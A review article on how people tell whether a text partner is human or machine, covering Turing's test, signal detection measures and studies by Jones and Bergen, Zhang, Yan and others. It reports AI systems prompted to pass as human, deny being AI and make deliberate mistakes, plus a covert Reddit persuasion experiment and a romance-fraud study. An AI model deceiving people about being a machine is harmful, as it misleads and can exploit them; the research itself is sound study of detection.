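# How people tell they are talking to a machine: behavioural cues and their reliability

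## Cues, tells and signatures, and how detection is measured

People who type or speak to a partner they cannot see sometimes have to work out whether it is a human or a computer program. They judge from its behaviour: how quickly it answers, how it writes or sounds, what it knows, and whether its account of itself is consistent. The mathematician Alan Turing gave the problem its best-known form in 1950, and psychologists now use methods from the study of perception and lying to measure how well people solve it.

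Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed an "imitation game" in which a questioner exchanges typed messages with hidden players and tries to tell which is which. In one sample exchange, the questioner asks a player to add 34957 to 70764. The player pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105621, but the correct total is 105721. Turing does not comment on the error or say whether a man or a machine made it, but elsewhere in the paper he explains why either might. Slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give away a man pretending to be a machine. Because "deadly accuracy" would expose a machine pretending to be a man, a machine built for the game would make mistakes on purpose, though a faulty one might choose an unsuitable sort of mistake. Timing and errors thus counted as evidence from the start, but Turing excluded tone of voice by having the players communicate by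 teleprinter.

Suppose a partner in a chat answers a long question within a second. The speed is a *cue* because a person can notice it and take it as evidence of what the partner is. It is a *tell* if it separates machines from people, meaning the machines in use answer that fast and people do not. It is a *signature* if the developer could slow the machine down but keeps it fast so that people can recognise it as a machine.

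A feature can be a cue, a tell or a signature without being the others. A quick "yes" may be a cue, because it makes a reader suspicious, but it is not a tell, because plenty of people can type "yes" within a second. A tell also holds only for particular systems at a particular time. In the games that Jones and Bergen (2026) ran for *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, software delayed each machine's messages according to their length, so an instant reply could no longer give a machine away. A customer-service chatbot may answer instantly only because nobody at the company thought about timing. Its speed is then a tell but not a signature, and the next version may lose it without anyone having decided to give up a safeguard.

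### Two-party and three-party tests

The game is now called the Turing test. In its original, three-party form, a judge questions two hidden witnesses, one human and one machine, and must say which is the human. In a two-party test, the judge talks to a single witness and decides whether it is a human or a machine. Turing also mentioned this shorter form, comparing it to a viva voce, an oral examination to find out whether a student understands something or has learnt it by rote.

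Jones and Bergen argue that the three-party form is harder for the machine to pass, because the judge can put the same question to a real person and compare the answers. A judge with only one witness has to rely on a mental picture of how people behave, which may be wrong. The three-party form also fixes the base rate, the share of machines among the witnesses, at one half. Jones explains in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the judges see both conversations on a split screen and know that one witness is a human and the other an AI. In a two-party test, a judge who thinks machines are rare can call every witness human.

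The machine in recent tests is usually a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to produce language. It writes each message based on its instructions and the conversation so far. A persona prompt consists of instructions that give the model a human character and a way of writing. Jones and Bergen's prompt described an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

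The usual score in a three-party test is the machine's *win rate*, the share of games in which the judge picks the machine as the human. The judge is right in the remaining games, so a win rate of 30% means that judges were right 70% of the time. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes, which corresponds to a win rate of at least 30%. Researchers now commonly require a win rate of 50%, the rate expected if judges guessed at random.

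A score of 50% is hard to interpret on its own, because inattentive judges will also produce it. Jones and Bergen therefore included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, as a check. Judges took it for the human in only 23% of games, so they could tell at least some machines from people.

Scores well above 50% are stranger. With the persona prompt, GPT-4.5 reached 73% over 254 games, which is too high to come from blind guessing. The judges must have picked up on some difference between the model and the people, but taken it as a sign that the model was human. Jones and Bergen consider the objection that the model therefore failed a test of indistinguishability. They answer that people differ in the same way, since judges comparing any two people may well find one more human than the other. On their account, the test measures how closely a witness fits the judge's idea of a human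 (or how badly it fits the judge's idea of an AI), so a machine can beat real people by meeting expectations that real people do not always meet.

### Hits, false alarms and d′

A two-party test calls for different numbers, because the judge can lean towards one answer. The *hit rate* is the share of machines that the judge calls machines. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of humans that the judge calls machines. Signal detection theory combines the two into a measure of sensitivity, d′ (read "d prime"):

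d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal, bell-shaped curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1.

The formula assumes that every conversation leaves the judge with an impression of how machine-like the partner seemed. Impressions of machines form one bell curve and impressions of people form another, and the two overlap. The distance between their peaks is d′, which is 0 if the curves lie on top of each other. The judge says "machine" whenever an impression passes some threshold. A wary judge sets a lower threshold than a trusting one and so gets more hits but also more false alarms. Changing the threshold doesn't move the curves, so d′ stays the same. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) point out in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* that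 the theory applies wherever people have to tell two kinds of stimulus apart.

Three hypothetical judges show why accuracy alone is a poor measure of how well someone detects machines. The reluctant judge avoids calling anyone a machine. The even-handed judge is equally willing to answer "human" or "machine". The random judge ignores the conversation and labels one partner in ten a machine at random.

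| Judge | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | Accuracy if half the partners are machines | Accuracy if 1 in 20 is a machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant | 0.40 | 0.10 | −0.25 − (−1.28) = 1.03 | 65% | 88% |
| Even-handed | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.52 − (−0.52) = 1.05 | 70% | 70% |
| Random | 0.10 | 0.10 | −1.28 − (−1.28) = 0 | 50% | 86% |

The reluctant judge misses 60% of the machines and the even-handed judge 30%, yet they separate machines from people about equally well. Where machines are rare, the random judge, who can't tell the two apart, is much more accurate than the even-handed one. This is because nearly everyone there is human, so anyone who leans towards answering "human" will look like a good detector.

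Research on lying provides a real example of this. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled results from 24,483 judges, who were right 54% of the time. They recognised 61% of truths but only 47% of lies, which gives a d′ of about 0.2 and a clear bias towards believing people.

Researchers often report the lean separately, as a number called β. With machines as the signal, β is 1 for a judge with no lean and above 1 for a judge who favours "human"; the even-handed judge scores 1.0 and the reluctant one 2.2. When d′ is 0, β is 1 however strongly the judge leans, so β barely reflects a lean in people who cannot tell humans from machines, and the raw rates are a better guide. Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, placed AI agents in small online teams and reported a β of 1.065,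 which they describe as a slight tendency towards "human". But their participants answered "human" nearly twice as often as "AI", even though 44% of the teammates they judged were AI agents.

Scores from the two kinds of test are not directly comparable either. Under the theory's usual assumptions, a judge with the even-handed judge's sensitivity would be right in about 77% of three-party games, against 70% of two-party ones, because the judge can compare two impressions instead of relying on one. It is therefore harder for a machine to hold judges to 50% in a three-party game than in a two-party one.

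### Cue use and cue validity

None of these scores shows why a judge fails. The partner's behaviour may carry too little information, or the judge may be looking at the wrong part of it. The lens model, developed by the psychologist Egon Brunswik, distinguishes these two causes, and *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) applied it to lying.

*Cue validity* is the correlation between a cue and the truth, such as whether a speaker is lying, while *cue use* is the correlation between the cue and the judge's decision. For example, the amount of detail in a story has a correlation of −0.20 with actual lying and −0.37 with being judged a liar. Liars tend to give fewer details, and judges tend to grow suspicious when details are missing, so this cue helps judges. A judge will do well overall when valid cues exist, when the judge responds to cues consistently, and when the most valid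 cues have the most influence on the judge's decision.

A cue can have one link without the other. If developers have slowed their machines to a human pace, a judge who suspects everyone who answers quickly is relying on a cue that has use but no validity. This judge will mistake fast typists for machines and miss the actual machines. A cue can also have validity without use. Yan and colleagues found that their AI agents used fewer function words (small grammatical words such as "the" and "of"), which few people would think of counting, and that participants' judgements did not follow this difference.

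Judges' accounts of their own methods are weak evidence of which cues they use. Hartwig and Bond cite a survey of 58 countries; in 51 of them, the most common belief about liars linked lying to gaze. Averting the gaze is not a valid sign of lying, and eye contact had a correlation of only −0.15 with the judgements people actually made, so they were not relying much on the cue they named most often. The same doubt applies to the reasons judges give after a Turing test. A judge who writes that the witness "had a typo" may have decided on other grounds, and some of Jones and Bergen's judges could offer only a gut feeling.

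Hartwig and Bond concluded that people rarely use the wrong cues to detect lies, but that the valid cues are weak, so making liars behave more differently from honest people would help more than teaching judges what to look for. Yan and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about AI teammates, because software could identify the agents from conversational cues that barely affected participants' verdicts. Which conclusion holds for a given machine matters because training cannot help where there are no cues to find. In the lens model, a signature adds a valid cue that dependably separates machines from people, but it does not help someone who never notices it or does not know what it means.

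### The presumption that a partner is human

All of this assumes a person who is actively judging, and in ordinary conversation hardly anyone is. Truth-default theory, set out by the communication scholar Timothy Levine in *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, holds that people believe one another and do not consider the possibility of a lie until something triggers suspicion. Levine thinks this is mostly good, because communication could not work without it and most people are honest most of the time. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) says the triggers include hidden goals, inconsistencies and warnings from third parties. Suspicious people can still lean towards belief, as did the participants whom Levine had made highly suspicious in his first experiment on lying.

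Yan and colleagues extend the idea from assuming that people are honest to assuming that they are human. Someone who writes fluently and responds to what others have said is taken for a person, and nobody thinks to question it. If that is right, a Turing test puts judges in an unusual state, because it warns them before the first message that they may be talking to a machine. Yan and colleagues told participants only that they would be working with other participants, let them talk for ten minutes, and then asked whether each teammate was human or AI, when it was too late to ask a trick question. The two designs measure different things, since a person who judges well in a test may never think to ask in daily life.

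The adaptive lie detector account is a rival explanation for the lean. On this account, people have no fixed default, and when the cues are poor they rely on what is usually true, which is that the speaker is honest. The two theories lead to different predictions about what happens as machines become common. If people presume a human partner until something triggers doubt, they would keep doing so for some time, whereas if they go by base rates, they should start to doubt sooner.

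Levine also argues that attention to verbal and nonverbal cues makes people poor lie detectors, and that there are much better ways to avoid being fooled. His argument is about lying, where the cues are weak, and it applies to machines only to the extent that their tells are weak too.

People's assumptions about whether they are talking to a machine depend on what they have heard beforehand. *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020) describes an experiment in which participants believed they were dealing with an AI system while a hidden person wrote the replies. Afterwards, the researchers asked how the system worked, without hinting at a trick. Only 13 participants (10.4%) suspected a human, mostly because the person had made a typing error or taken too long to answer. Turing expected much the same faults to give away a man posing as a machine.

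## How often people can tell in a text conversation

In live three-party tests, judges have caught one language model every time and another in only 27% of games. The second model was more advanced, but it also had detailed instructions on how to seem human. When it had only brief instructions, judges caught it in 64% of games. Any detection rate therefore applies only to the model, prompt and kind of conversation tested.

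### Five minutes with a human and a machine

The 27% and the 64% come from Jones and Bergen, who released their results in 2025 and published them in the journal *PNAS* in May 2026. They recruited 126 psychology students at UC San Diego, who earned course credit, and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Everyone played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human witness, with people from their own group.

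The judge wrote first to both witnesses. They then took turns, with a limit of 300 characters per message. A game lasted up to five minutes, but the judge could end it sooner by making a decision. The typical game lasted 4.2 minutes and had eight messages. The judge then picked one witness as the human, rated their own confidence in the choice and gave a written reason. Jones and Bergen did not tell judges whether they had been right, so judges could not learn from one round to the next.

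In the short prompt, Jones and Bergen told a model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the judge that it was human. They also included facts any participant would know, such as recent news and what the study paid. The persona prompt added the introverted young person who uses slang. They chose this character after trying five prompts and seven models. They ran OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B with both prompts, and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, with only the short one. ELIZA follows fixed rules and takes no prompt.

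The 1,023 games produced these win rates:

| Machine | Students | Online workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, short prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, short prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, short prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Across all the games, judges were right 53% of the time, but that average depends mostly on which machines they met. The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate. Without it, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better in either group than ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s. Bergen's explanation, in UC San Diego's account of the study, is that the models can appear human but are less able to work out on their own how to do so.

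Careless judging explains only some of ELIZA's wins. Some judges thought it was a person because it sounded so unlike a modern chatbot. Its replies were sarcastic or rude, and these judges did not expect that from an AI.

Every machine did worse against the students. Jones and Bergen suggest that students had more in common with their human witnesses and could ask about campus lunch spots or the latest slang. The persona might also have contributed, since a teenager who uses slang is an odd match for online workers whose average age was 39. That cannot be the whole reason, because students were also better at catching the models without a persona. Students did better with nearly every line of questioning, so their advantage may have depended little on what they asked.

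Nothing participants reported about themselves, including age, knowledge of language models and frequent use of chatbots, predicted accuracy in both groups. Students who thought they had done well generally had, but online workers' estimates of their own accuracy were unrelated to their results.

### What judges asked, and the reasons they gave

Jones and Bergen sorted the judges' questions into types, and a game could count under more than one type. Judges made small talk in 61% of games, asking about the witness's day or job, and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. They asked outright whether the witness was human in 19%, and in 13% they checked whether it knew about its surroundings, such as the weather or the layout of the chat window. Only 12% of games included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning, the sort Turing had imagined.

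The most accurate judges typed nonsense or made some other bizarre remark, or they tried to override the model's instructions with their own. Both approaches were rare. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful. Jones and Bergen point out that models learn from a great deal of writing about how it feels to be in love or have the wind on one's face, so they can easily produce more of it.

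Typing nonsense may not make someone a good judge. An odd message may work because it takes the model outside the conversations it can imitate well, but the people who thought of sending one may have been sharper judges who would have done well anyway. Jones and Bergen let judges choose their own questions, so separating the two explanations would require an experiment that assigns approaches at random.

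When judges explained their verdicts, 27% of their reasons concerned style, such as a typing error or wording that seemed more human. Another 23% concerned the flow of the conversation, such as a witness who kept avoiding questions. Judges were most often right when their reasons concerned how a witness handled questions or what the witness did not know. One judge, for example, noticed that a witness always asked a question back. A witness who got something wrong, or had never heard of something that any AI would know, was usually a person.

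Turing predicted that a machine would need to make mistakes on purpose, and Bergen says the successful models won partly by making human-like mistakes. Ignorance was still a useful cue in these games, but few judges asked the questions that would have exposed it.

### Earlier tests with one partner

Before the three-party study, some of the same researchers ran a two-party test, reported in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025). Participants talked for five minutes to either a person or a machine, then said which they thought it was. They judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and ELIZA 22% of the time.

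Judges had some ability to tell GPT-4 from a person, even though they called it human 54% of the time. That rate is close to what guessing would produce, but in a two-party test it should be compared with how often judges call real people human, which was higher. The paper's title claims rather more than this result supports.

Jones and Bergen note that GPT-4o with a persona prompt reached 77% in the same kind of test, far above its 21% in their own three-party games. In those games, GPT-4o had no persona and judges could compare it with a person. Both differences could help explain the gap, but neither study shows how much each contributed. Two other teams ran three-party tests on older models, and their judges were right more than 90% of the time.

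The largest test by far was *Human or Not?*, an online game that ran in 2023. According to *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026), more than 1.5 million people held over 10 million conversations in the game's first month. Each conversation lasted two minutes, with strict turn-taking, short messages and a time limit on every reply. The bots had life stories, used slang, made deliberate mistakes and sometimes left mid-game.

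Players were right 68% of the time overall but only 60% of the time when the partner was a bot, so they must have recognised more than 68% of the people they met. That puts d′, a measure of how well they told bots from people, at 0.7 or higher. By that measure they did much better than people do at detecting lies, though they leaned towards answering "human". The players had come to play a guessing game, and the bots ran on models from early 2023, so the result is weak evidence of how people would do now.

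### Reading a conversation and taking part in one

In *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues tested people who took part in a conversation and people who only read an exchange between strangers and so couldn't ask their own questions. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in October 2026, but the figures that follow come from the September 2025 version.

Researchers collected conversations of 24 messages between two people, two machines, or one of each. The conversations covered everyday subjects such as food, sport and films, and the people in them did not know whether their partner was a human or a machine. The machines included BlenderBot, a chatbot from Meta, and several of OpenAI's GPT models. A separate group of 504 judges then read the first 3 to 24 messages of various conversations and decided whether each speaker was a human or a machine.

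These readers recognised the human speakers 66% of the time and the machines 47% of the time. In signal detection terms, that is a hit rate of 0.47, a false-alarm rate of 0.34 and a d′ of about 0.3, not much better than people do at detecting lies. Readers called BlenderBot human 67% of the time when it talked to another copy of itself, compared with 64% for people talking to other people.

Readers were better at telling people from machines when a conversation included one of each. In those conversations they identified 56% of the machines and 68% of the people, a d′ of about 0.6, compared with about 0.2 when both speakers were of the same kind. The person's messages seem to have given readers a basis for comparison, which is the advantage Jones and Bergen claim for the three-party test.

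Readers got only slightly better with longer excerpts. Telling them that half of the speakers were human made no significant difference, so their errors did not come from misjudging how common machines were.

The researchers had also removed some evidence before the readers saw it. When two GPT-3 models got stuck repeating themselves, the researchers generated the conversation again, and they cut overlong replies from the newest models to a human length. They left the human messages uncorrected. The editing makes the test a fairer comparison of conversational style, but anyone who met the same models unedited would have had more clues.

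Zhang and colleagues then built a phone app for live three-party tests. The judge questioned a person and GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, for 1, 5, 10 or 20 exchanges and decided which was which. Judges were right every time, even when the researchers asked the person to pretend to be a machine.

Zhang and colleagues offer several explanations for the difference between the readers and the live judges:

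- Live judges were trying to expose the machine and could choose questions for that purpose. The speakers in the transcripts had no such aim and were just chatting.
- Live judges could also choose the subject. They could ask about age and family, where GPT-3.5 did poorly despite having an invented life story, or bring up technical chemistry and physics, which it discussed too easily for an ordinary person.
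- GPT-3.5 sometimes refused a question and, in refusing, announced that it was an AI program.
- People typed on phones, and their replies varied in length and speed. The researchers limited the model's replies and delayed them, but differences remained.

In a second live experiment, the researchers replaced GPT-3.5 with Meta's LLaMA-3-70B, switched off its safeguards and ran 188 more trials with 28 participants. Judges were no longer always right, although they did better the longer they talked. Refusals and confessions had probably helped the earlier judges get some answers right, but it is impossible to say how many because the model changed along with the safeguards.

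Live questioning doesn't guarantee that people will detect a machine. Jones and Bergen's judges could ask anything and had a real person for comparison, yet they did worse against GPT-4.5 with a persona than Zhang and colleagues' readers did against any machine reported in their study. The advantage of live questioning depends on the machine's answers revealing what it is. They reveal much less when the model stays in character, says it doesn't know things and declines questions the way a bored teenager would.

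Readers also missed cues in the text. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple program to classify single sentences as human or machine, and it correctly identified 67% of the machines' sentences and 65% of the people's. The program detected BlenderBot more easily than any other machine, although human readers found it the hardest to detect. BlenderBot's sentences evidently had some regularity that people either did not notice or took as a sign of a human author.

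### Picking out the humans in a group chat

Di Maio and colleagues studied group conversations. In their Turing Hotel, four participants, some human and some machine, chatted for three minutes under the names A, B, C and D. They had no set topic and did not know how many of the others were human. Afterwards everyone, including the machines, had to name the humans in the group. The study involved 17 people and four fairly small open models, which anyone can download and run. The largest had about 20 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), compared with 405 billion for the LLaMa model that Jones and Bergen used.

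People were 72% accurate. They identified 66% of the humans, but half of the partners they named as human were machines. Di Maio and colleagues compare the 72% with a chance level of 12.5% because, they say, an answer counted as correct only if it named all the humans in the room and nobody else. People are unlikely to have scored 72% under that rule if half of their picks were wrong. The three figures are much more consistent if each partner was scored separately.

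On that reading, the 72% is less impressive than it sounds, because a judge who called every partner a machine would have scored the same. That judge would make one mistake for each human. People made just as many mistakes in total, because they missed some of the humans and, if half of their picks were wrong, also made one wrong pick for every human they correctly identified.

The participants were nevertheless much better than such a judge at telling humans from machines. They judged about two thirds of the humans to be human, but about a quarter of the machines, which gives a d′ of roughly 1.1. That is well above chance and about the sensitivity of the even-handed judge in the earlier table of hypothetical judges.

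The models were not very hard to identify. People averaged 5.3 words per message, while the models wrote messages more than three times as long and sent about three and a half times as many. Length cannot fully explain the results, because people identified the wordiest model about as accurately as the others. Accuracy ranged from 64% against one of the mid-sized models to 74% against the largest, so these results show no sign that larger models are harder to identify.

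The study had 17 participants, 13 of whom worked in computing, so none of these percentages is precise. But it makes it unlikely that people can no longer recognise machines in text, because small models with ordinary prompts still stood out, even when people had to follow several partners at once.

### Do the models pass?

Jones and Bergen conclude that GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B pass the Turing test, as does GPT-5, which they tested later. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* also treats the test, at least as first conceived, as one that machines can now pass. Others disagree. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, distinguishes three views: that the models have passed and are intelligent, that they have passed without being intelligent, and that they have not passed. Most of the dispute is about intelligence, but several objections also bear on whether people can detect machines.

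One objection is that a model passes if its win rate is not significantly below 50%, so it could pass just because the experiment was too small or badly run to detect a difference. Jones and Bergen reply that the same judges reliably identified ELIZA as a machine, so the experiment could detect a large difference. They add that GPT-4.5 with a persona scored significantly above 50% in both groups, a result that doesn't depend on failing to find a difference.

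The reply works for GPT-4.5 but is weaker for LLaMa. Among students, LLaMa with a persona won 49 of 108 games. Its true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 55%, so students may have been able to identify it nearly two times in three. The standard for passing, a win rate not significantly below 50%, is easy to meet with so few games. GPT-4.5 with only the short prompt met it among online workers despite winning just 32 of 76 games. Participants' success in identifying ELIZA does not show that the experiment could have detected a subtler difference.

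Critics can also blame the judges, who had no training and earned nothing extra for being right. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* describes the Turing test as a test of the observer's gullibility. That is a serious objection to using it to measure intelligence, but gullibility is close to what the test should measure when the aim is to learn how often people mistake machines for humans.

It is uncertain whether people with more expertise or practice would do much better. In Jones and Bergen's study, people who knew more about language models or used chatbots more often had no consistent advantage. Zhang and colleagues had some readers practise, telling them after each judgement whether it was right, and found only a small improvement that could have been due to chance. They also tested 33 AI experts, who were better than other people at recognising machine-written answers but no better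 at recognising human ones. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that nobody has yet tried experts, longer practice or prizes for accuracy in their version of the test.

The chats were also short, so Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 new online participants and games that always ran for the full 15 minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. GPT-5 won 59% of its games, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%. Judges exchanged a median of 22 messages with each witness, nearly three times as many as before, and still could not pick out GPT-5 or LLaMa.

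The extra time may have helped judges a little. LLaMa won 56% of the longer games, the same as its overall figure in the five-minute games. But the participants in the longer games were all online workers, and among online workers LLaMa had won 65% of the five-minute games. ELIZA fell from 27% to 17% in the same comparison. Either drop alone could be due to chance. In the longer games, judges who exchanged more messages were no more accurate, so if time did help, it was not simply by allowing more questions. The effect of extra time can't be measured for GPT-5, because there were no five-minute games with it.

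The last objection is that the researchers may deserve the credit for passing the test, because they wrote the persona prompt and the models mostly failed without it. Jones and Bergen answer that every program needs instructions of some kind, and that developers could train a model to behave the same way without a prompt. They concede that the models' failure with the short prompt is significant, and that they do not know how far the results depend on this particular persona. They also concede that the human witnesses might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

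The objection is somewhat persuasive as an argument about what the models understand, but it doesn't make machines easier to recognise, because a person who wants to deceive others can also write a prompt. Jones says that making these models indistinguishable from people is relatively easy, and that people who meet strangers online should be much less confident that they are talking to a human. The results without a persona are a better guide to an ordinary, undisguised chatbot.

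### Longer contact, and contact without warning

Fifteen minutes is short compared with an online friendship or a fraud, and every judge in these tests knew that a machine might be present. Jones and Bergen suggest tests lasting an hour or more, which would better show how well a model could keep up a long deception. Two projects from 2025 came closer to such conditions, but neither was designed to measure detection as a Turing test does.

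Researchers at the University of Zurich used several accounts to post AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They did not tell the forum's users during the experiment. Some accounts claimed personal experience that no machine could have, and one posed as a trauma counsellor. The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. In a draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?*, the researchers wrote that users had never raised concerns that AI might have produced the comments.

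This fits the idea that people presume a human author until something makes them doubt it, but it is weak evidence that users could not have told the accounts were machines. The researchers did not ask users to classify the accounts, so there is no hit rate or false-alarm rate, and a reader who had doubts could have scrolled on without saying so. The forum's rules also forbid users to accuse one another of posting AI-written text, which makes their silence even harder to interpret. Most of the contact was through written arguments, with little back-and-forth in which users could question the accounts.

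The other project concerned romance baiting, a fraud in which a stranger builds an emotional relationship by text message and then exploits it for money. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel et al., 2025) compared a language model with human operators in conversations that went on for days. Participants did not know which of their partners was the machine. They trusted the model more, and 46% complied with a request from it, compared with 18% for the human operators.

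These results show that a model can keep up a relationship for much longer than a Turing test lasts without losing the other person's trust. They don't give a detection rate, because people may have complied despite doubting that the partner was human, or refused for other reasons.

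## The cues people rely on and the cues that work

When judges in a Turing test fail to spot a machine, researchers usually can't tell whether the judges had too little evidence or misread what they had, because they record the judges' verdicts and reasons but don't measure what the messages contained. Yan and colleagues also measured the messages in their study of online teams, released in May 2026. They found strong cues in the agents' messages, which participants either ignored or read the wrong way round.

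### Teams with undisclosed AI members

The 786 participants worked in 471 teams of three. Some teams were all human, some had two people and one AI agent, and some had one person and two agents. Each team either ranked items by their value for survival after a plane crash in winter, decided whether a self-driving car should kill its passenger or ten pedestrians, or invented a film plot about a powerful AI. Afterwards, each participant marked both teammates as "human", "AI" or "not sure" and wrote a short explanation.

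Yan and colleagues controlled the agents with prompts alone. Some agents encouraged their teammates and others argued with them. All had instructions to write casually in messages of up to 20 words, make small spelling mistakes and deny being an AI if asked. A program checked the chat about every 25 seconds and gave each agent an even chance of writing, so the agents couldn't reply to everything at once.

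Participants made 1,572 judgements:

| Teammate | Called AI | Called human | Not sure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent | 217 | 358 | 110 | 685 |
| Person | 245 | 495 | 147 | 887 |

The hit rate is 217 out of 685, or 0.317, and the false-alarm rate is 245 out of 887, or 0.276. That gives a sensitivity of:

d′ = z(0.317) − z(0.276) = −0.476 − (−0.595) ≈ 0.12

The 95% confidence interval for d′ runs from about −0.01 to 0.26, so participants had little or no ability to tell agents from people. Both rates count "not sure" as not saying "AI". Excluding those answers raises the rates to 0.38 and 0.33, but d′ is still 0.12.

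The mixed teams of two people and one agent give the fairest comparison, because each participant met both a person and an agent in the same chat. In those teams, d′ was 0.02 when the agent was argumentative and −0.07 when it was supportive.

There is faint evidence that participants noticed a difference between agents and people. On a seven-point scale of how human a teammate seemed, they rated agents 5.1 on average and people 5.4, a gap too large to be chance. Even the supportive agents averaged only 5.2, so annoyance at the argumentative ones doesn't explain the gap. But it was far too small for participants to reliably tell agents from people.

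In Yan and colleagues' study, individual participants' d′ scores clustered around zero and were unrelated to their personality, education or knowledge of AI. The paper concludes from this that detection was uniformly poor, but the data don't support that conclusion because each participant judged only two teammates, far too few to measure one person's sensitivity. A minority of good detectors could easily be hidden in these results.

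### Reading a cue the wrong way round

To compare the cues people rely on with the cues that work, Yan and colleagues scored each teammate's messages on ten features, six of which are in the table. Each figure shows how the odds change when a teammate scores one standard deviation higher on that feature and the other features stay the same: ×2 means the odds double, and ×0.5 means they halve.

| Feature | Cue use: odds that participants say "AI" | Cue validity: odds that the teammate is an AI (mixed teams) | Cue validity: odds that the teammate is an AI (all teams) |
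|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational manner | ×0.79 | ×10.8 | ×9.0 |
| Slower replies | ×0.81 | no clear link | ×1.8 |
| More function words | no clear link | ×0.25 | ×0.23 |
| More positive tone | no clear link | ×3.1 | ×3.7 |
| More varied vocabulary | no clear link | ×1.5 | ×1.6 |
| More negations, such as "not" | no clear link | no clear link | ×3.2 |

The score for conversational manner counts words like "yeah", "okay" and "lol", which participants took as a sign of a person. But in the mixed teams, a teammate who scored one standard deviation higher had about eleven times the odds of being an AI. This is probably because the AIs were prompted to use casual language in at least 90% of messages, and people discussing a plane crash with strangers apparently didn't write that way.

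Participants also took slow replies as a sign of a person. In the mixed teams, timing gave no useful evidence either way, and across all the teams, slower replies were associated with AI. That association may have more to do with the makeup of the teams than with the agents, because some teams had two agents and one person. In those teams the whole chat may have been slow because two of the three members could write only when the program allowed it.

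Anyone who relied heavily on a conversational manner would have scored below chance. Participants scored close to chance because they didn't rely heavily on any of the ten features. A statistical model that used the features to predict participants' verdicts did barely better than guessing.

Participants' verdicts were more closely related to how human and how trustworthy a teammate seemed overall. Their explanations averaged 12 words, and about 60% fell under one broad theme of sounding or responding like a human. "Fast" was the most distinctive word both in explanations for correctly identifying an agent and in those for mistaking a person for one. "Slang" and "emotions" were typical of explanations for mistaking an agent for a person.

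Participants rated the supportive agents as much more supportive than the argumentative ones and trusted them more. But noticing how their teammates behaved barely helped them tell which ones were machines.

### What software can add up

Yan and colleagues also trained a statistical model to identify the agents from the same ten features and the type of task. For each of 149 mixed teams, it picked the member most likely to be the agent, and it was right 95.3% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. It did just as well without timing information. Given a random agent and a random person, it rated the agent more machine-like about 98% of the time. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, that corresponds to a d′ of about 3, compared with 0.12 for the participants.

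The software does better partly because it can count words across messages. A typical team exchanged about 35 messages, roughly a dozen from each member. When a shortage of words like "the" and "of" is spread over a dozen short messages, no single message looks odd. To notice the shortage, a person would have to keep a running tally for every teammate while also debating which items to save.

Software can also combine many weak cues. If cues are independent, their sensitivities combine like this:

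d′ (combined) = √(d′₁² + d′₂² + … + d′ₙ²)

Suppose ten independent cues each have a d′ of 0.5. An unbiased judge who uses one of them will be right 60% of the time. A judge who uses all ten will have a combined d′ of about 1.6 and be right 79% of the time. Real cues overlap, so the gain is usually smaller, and a person who forms one overall impression may get hardly any of it.

The software's other advantages make the comparison less fair to people. It was trained on other teams with the agents labelled, so it could be trained to use the fact that chatty teammates tended to be agents. Participants had only one conversation to judge from, and nobody had told them which teammates were agents. The software also had to pick exactly one agent from each team, whereas participants did not know that there were any.

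The 95.3% is also specific to these agents. Yan and colleagues tested the software on teams it had not seen, but those teams' agents followed the same prompts as the ones it had learned from. A developer could remove the strongest tell by telling the agents to use fewer casual words. The result shows that the messages contained plenty of evidence, but not that people could learn to use it or that it would still be there in the next version.

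### Colloquial Finnish

In a test in Finland, people relied much more heavily on a misleading cue. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (September 2026), Segersven and Henttonen expected Finnish to be hard for a language model because there is less Finnish than English text to learn from and because everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the formal written language.

Each of the study's 36 participants played the judge while answering another judge's questions as the hidden human. In each round, the judge wrote a question, saw one answer from a person and one from ChatGPT 5.2, chose the one they thought was human, rated their confidence and gave a reason. Judges completed at least three rounds before making a final decision. Games had no time limit and lasted between 30 and 100 minutes.

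Segersven and Henttonen asked the model to write its own prompt instead of inventing a persona themselves. The prompt called for everyday expressions, small hesitations and the occasional inconsistency. They added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answer, which removed length as a possible cue.

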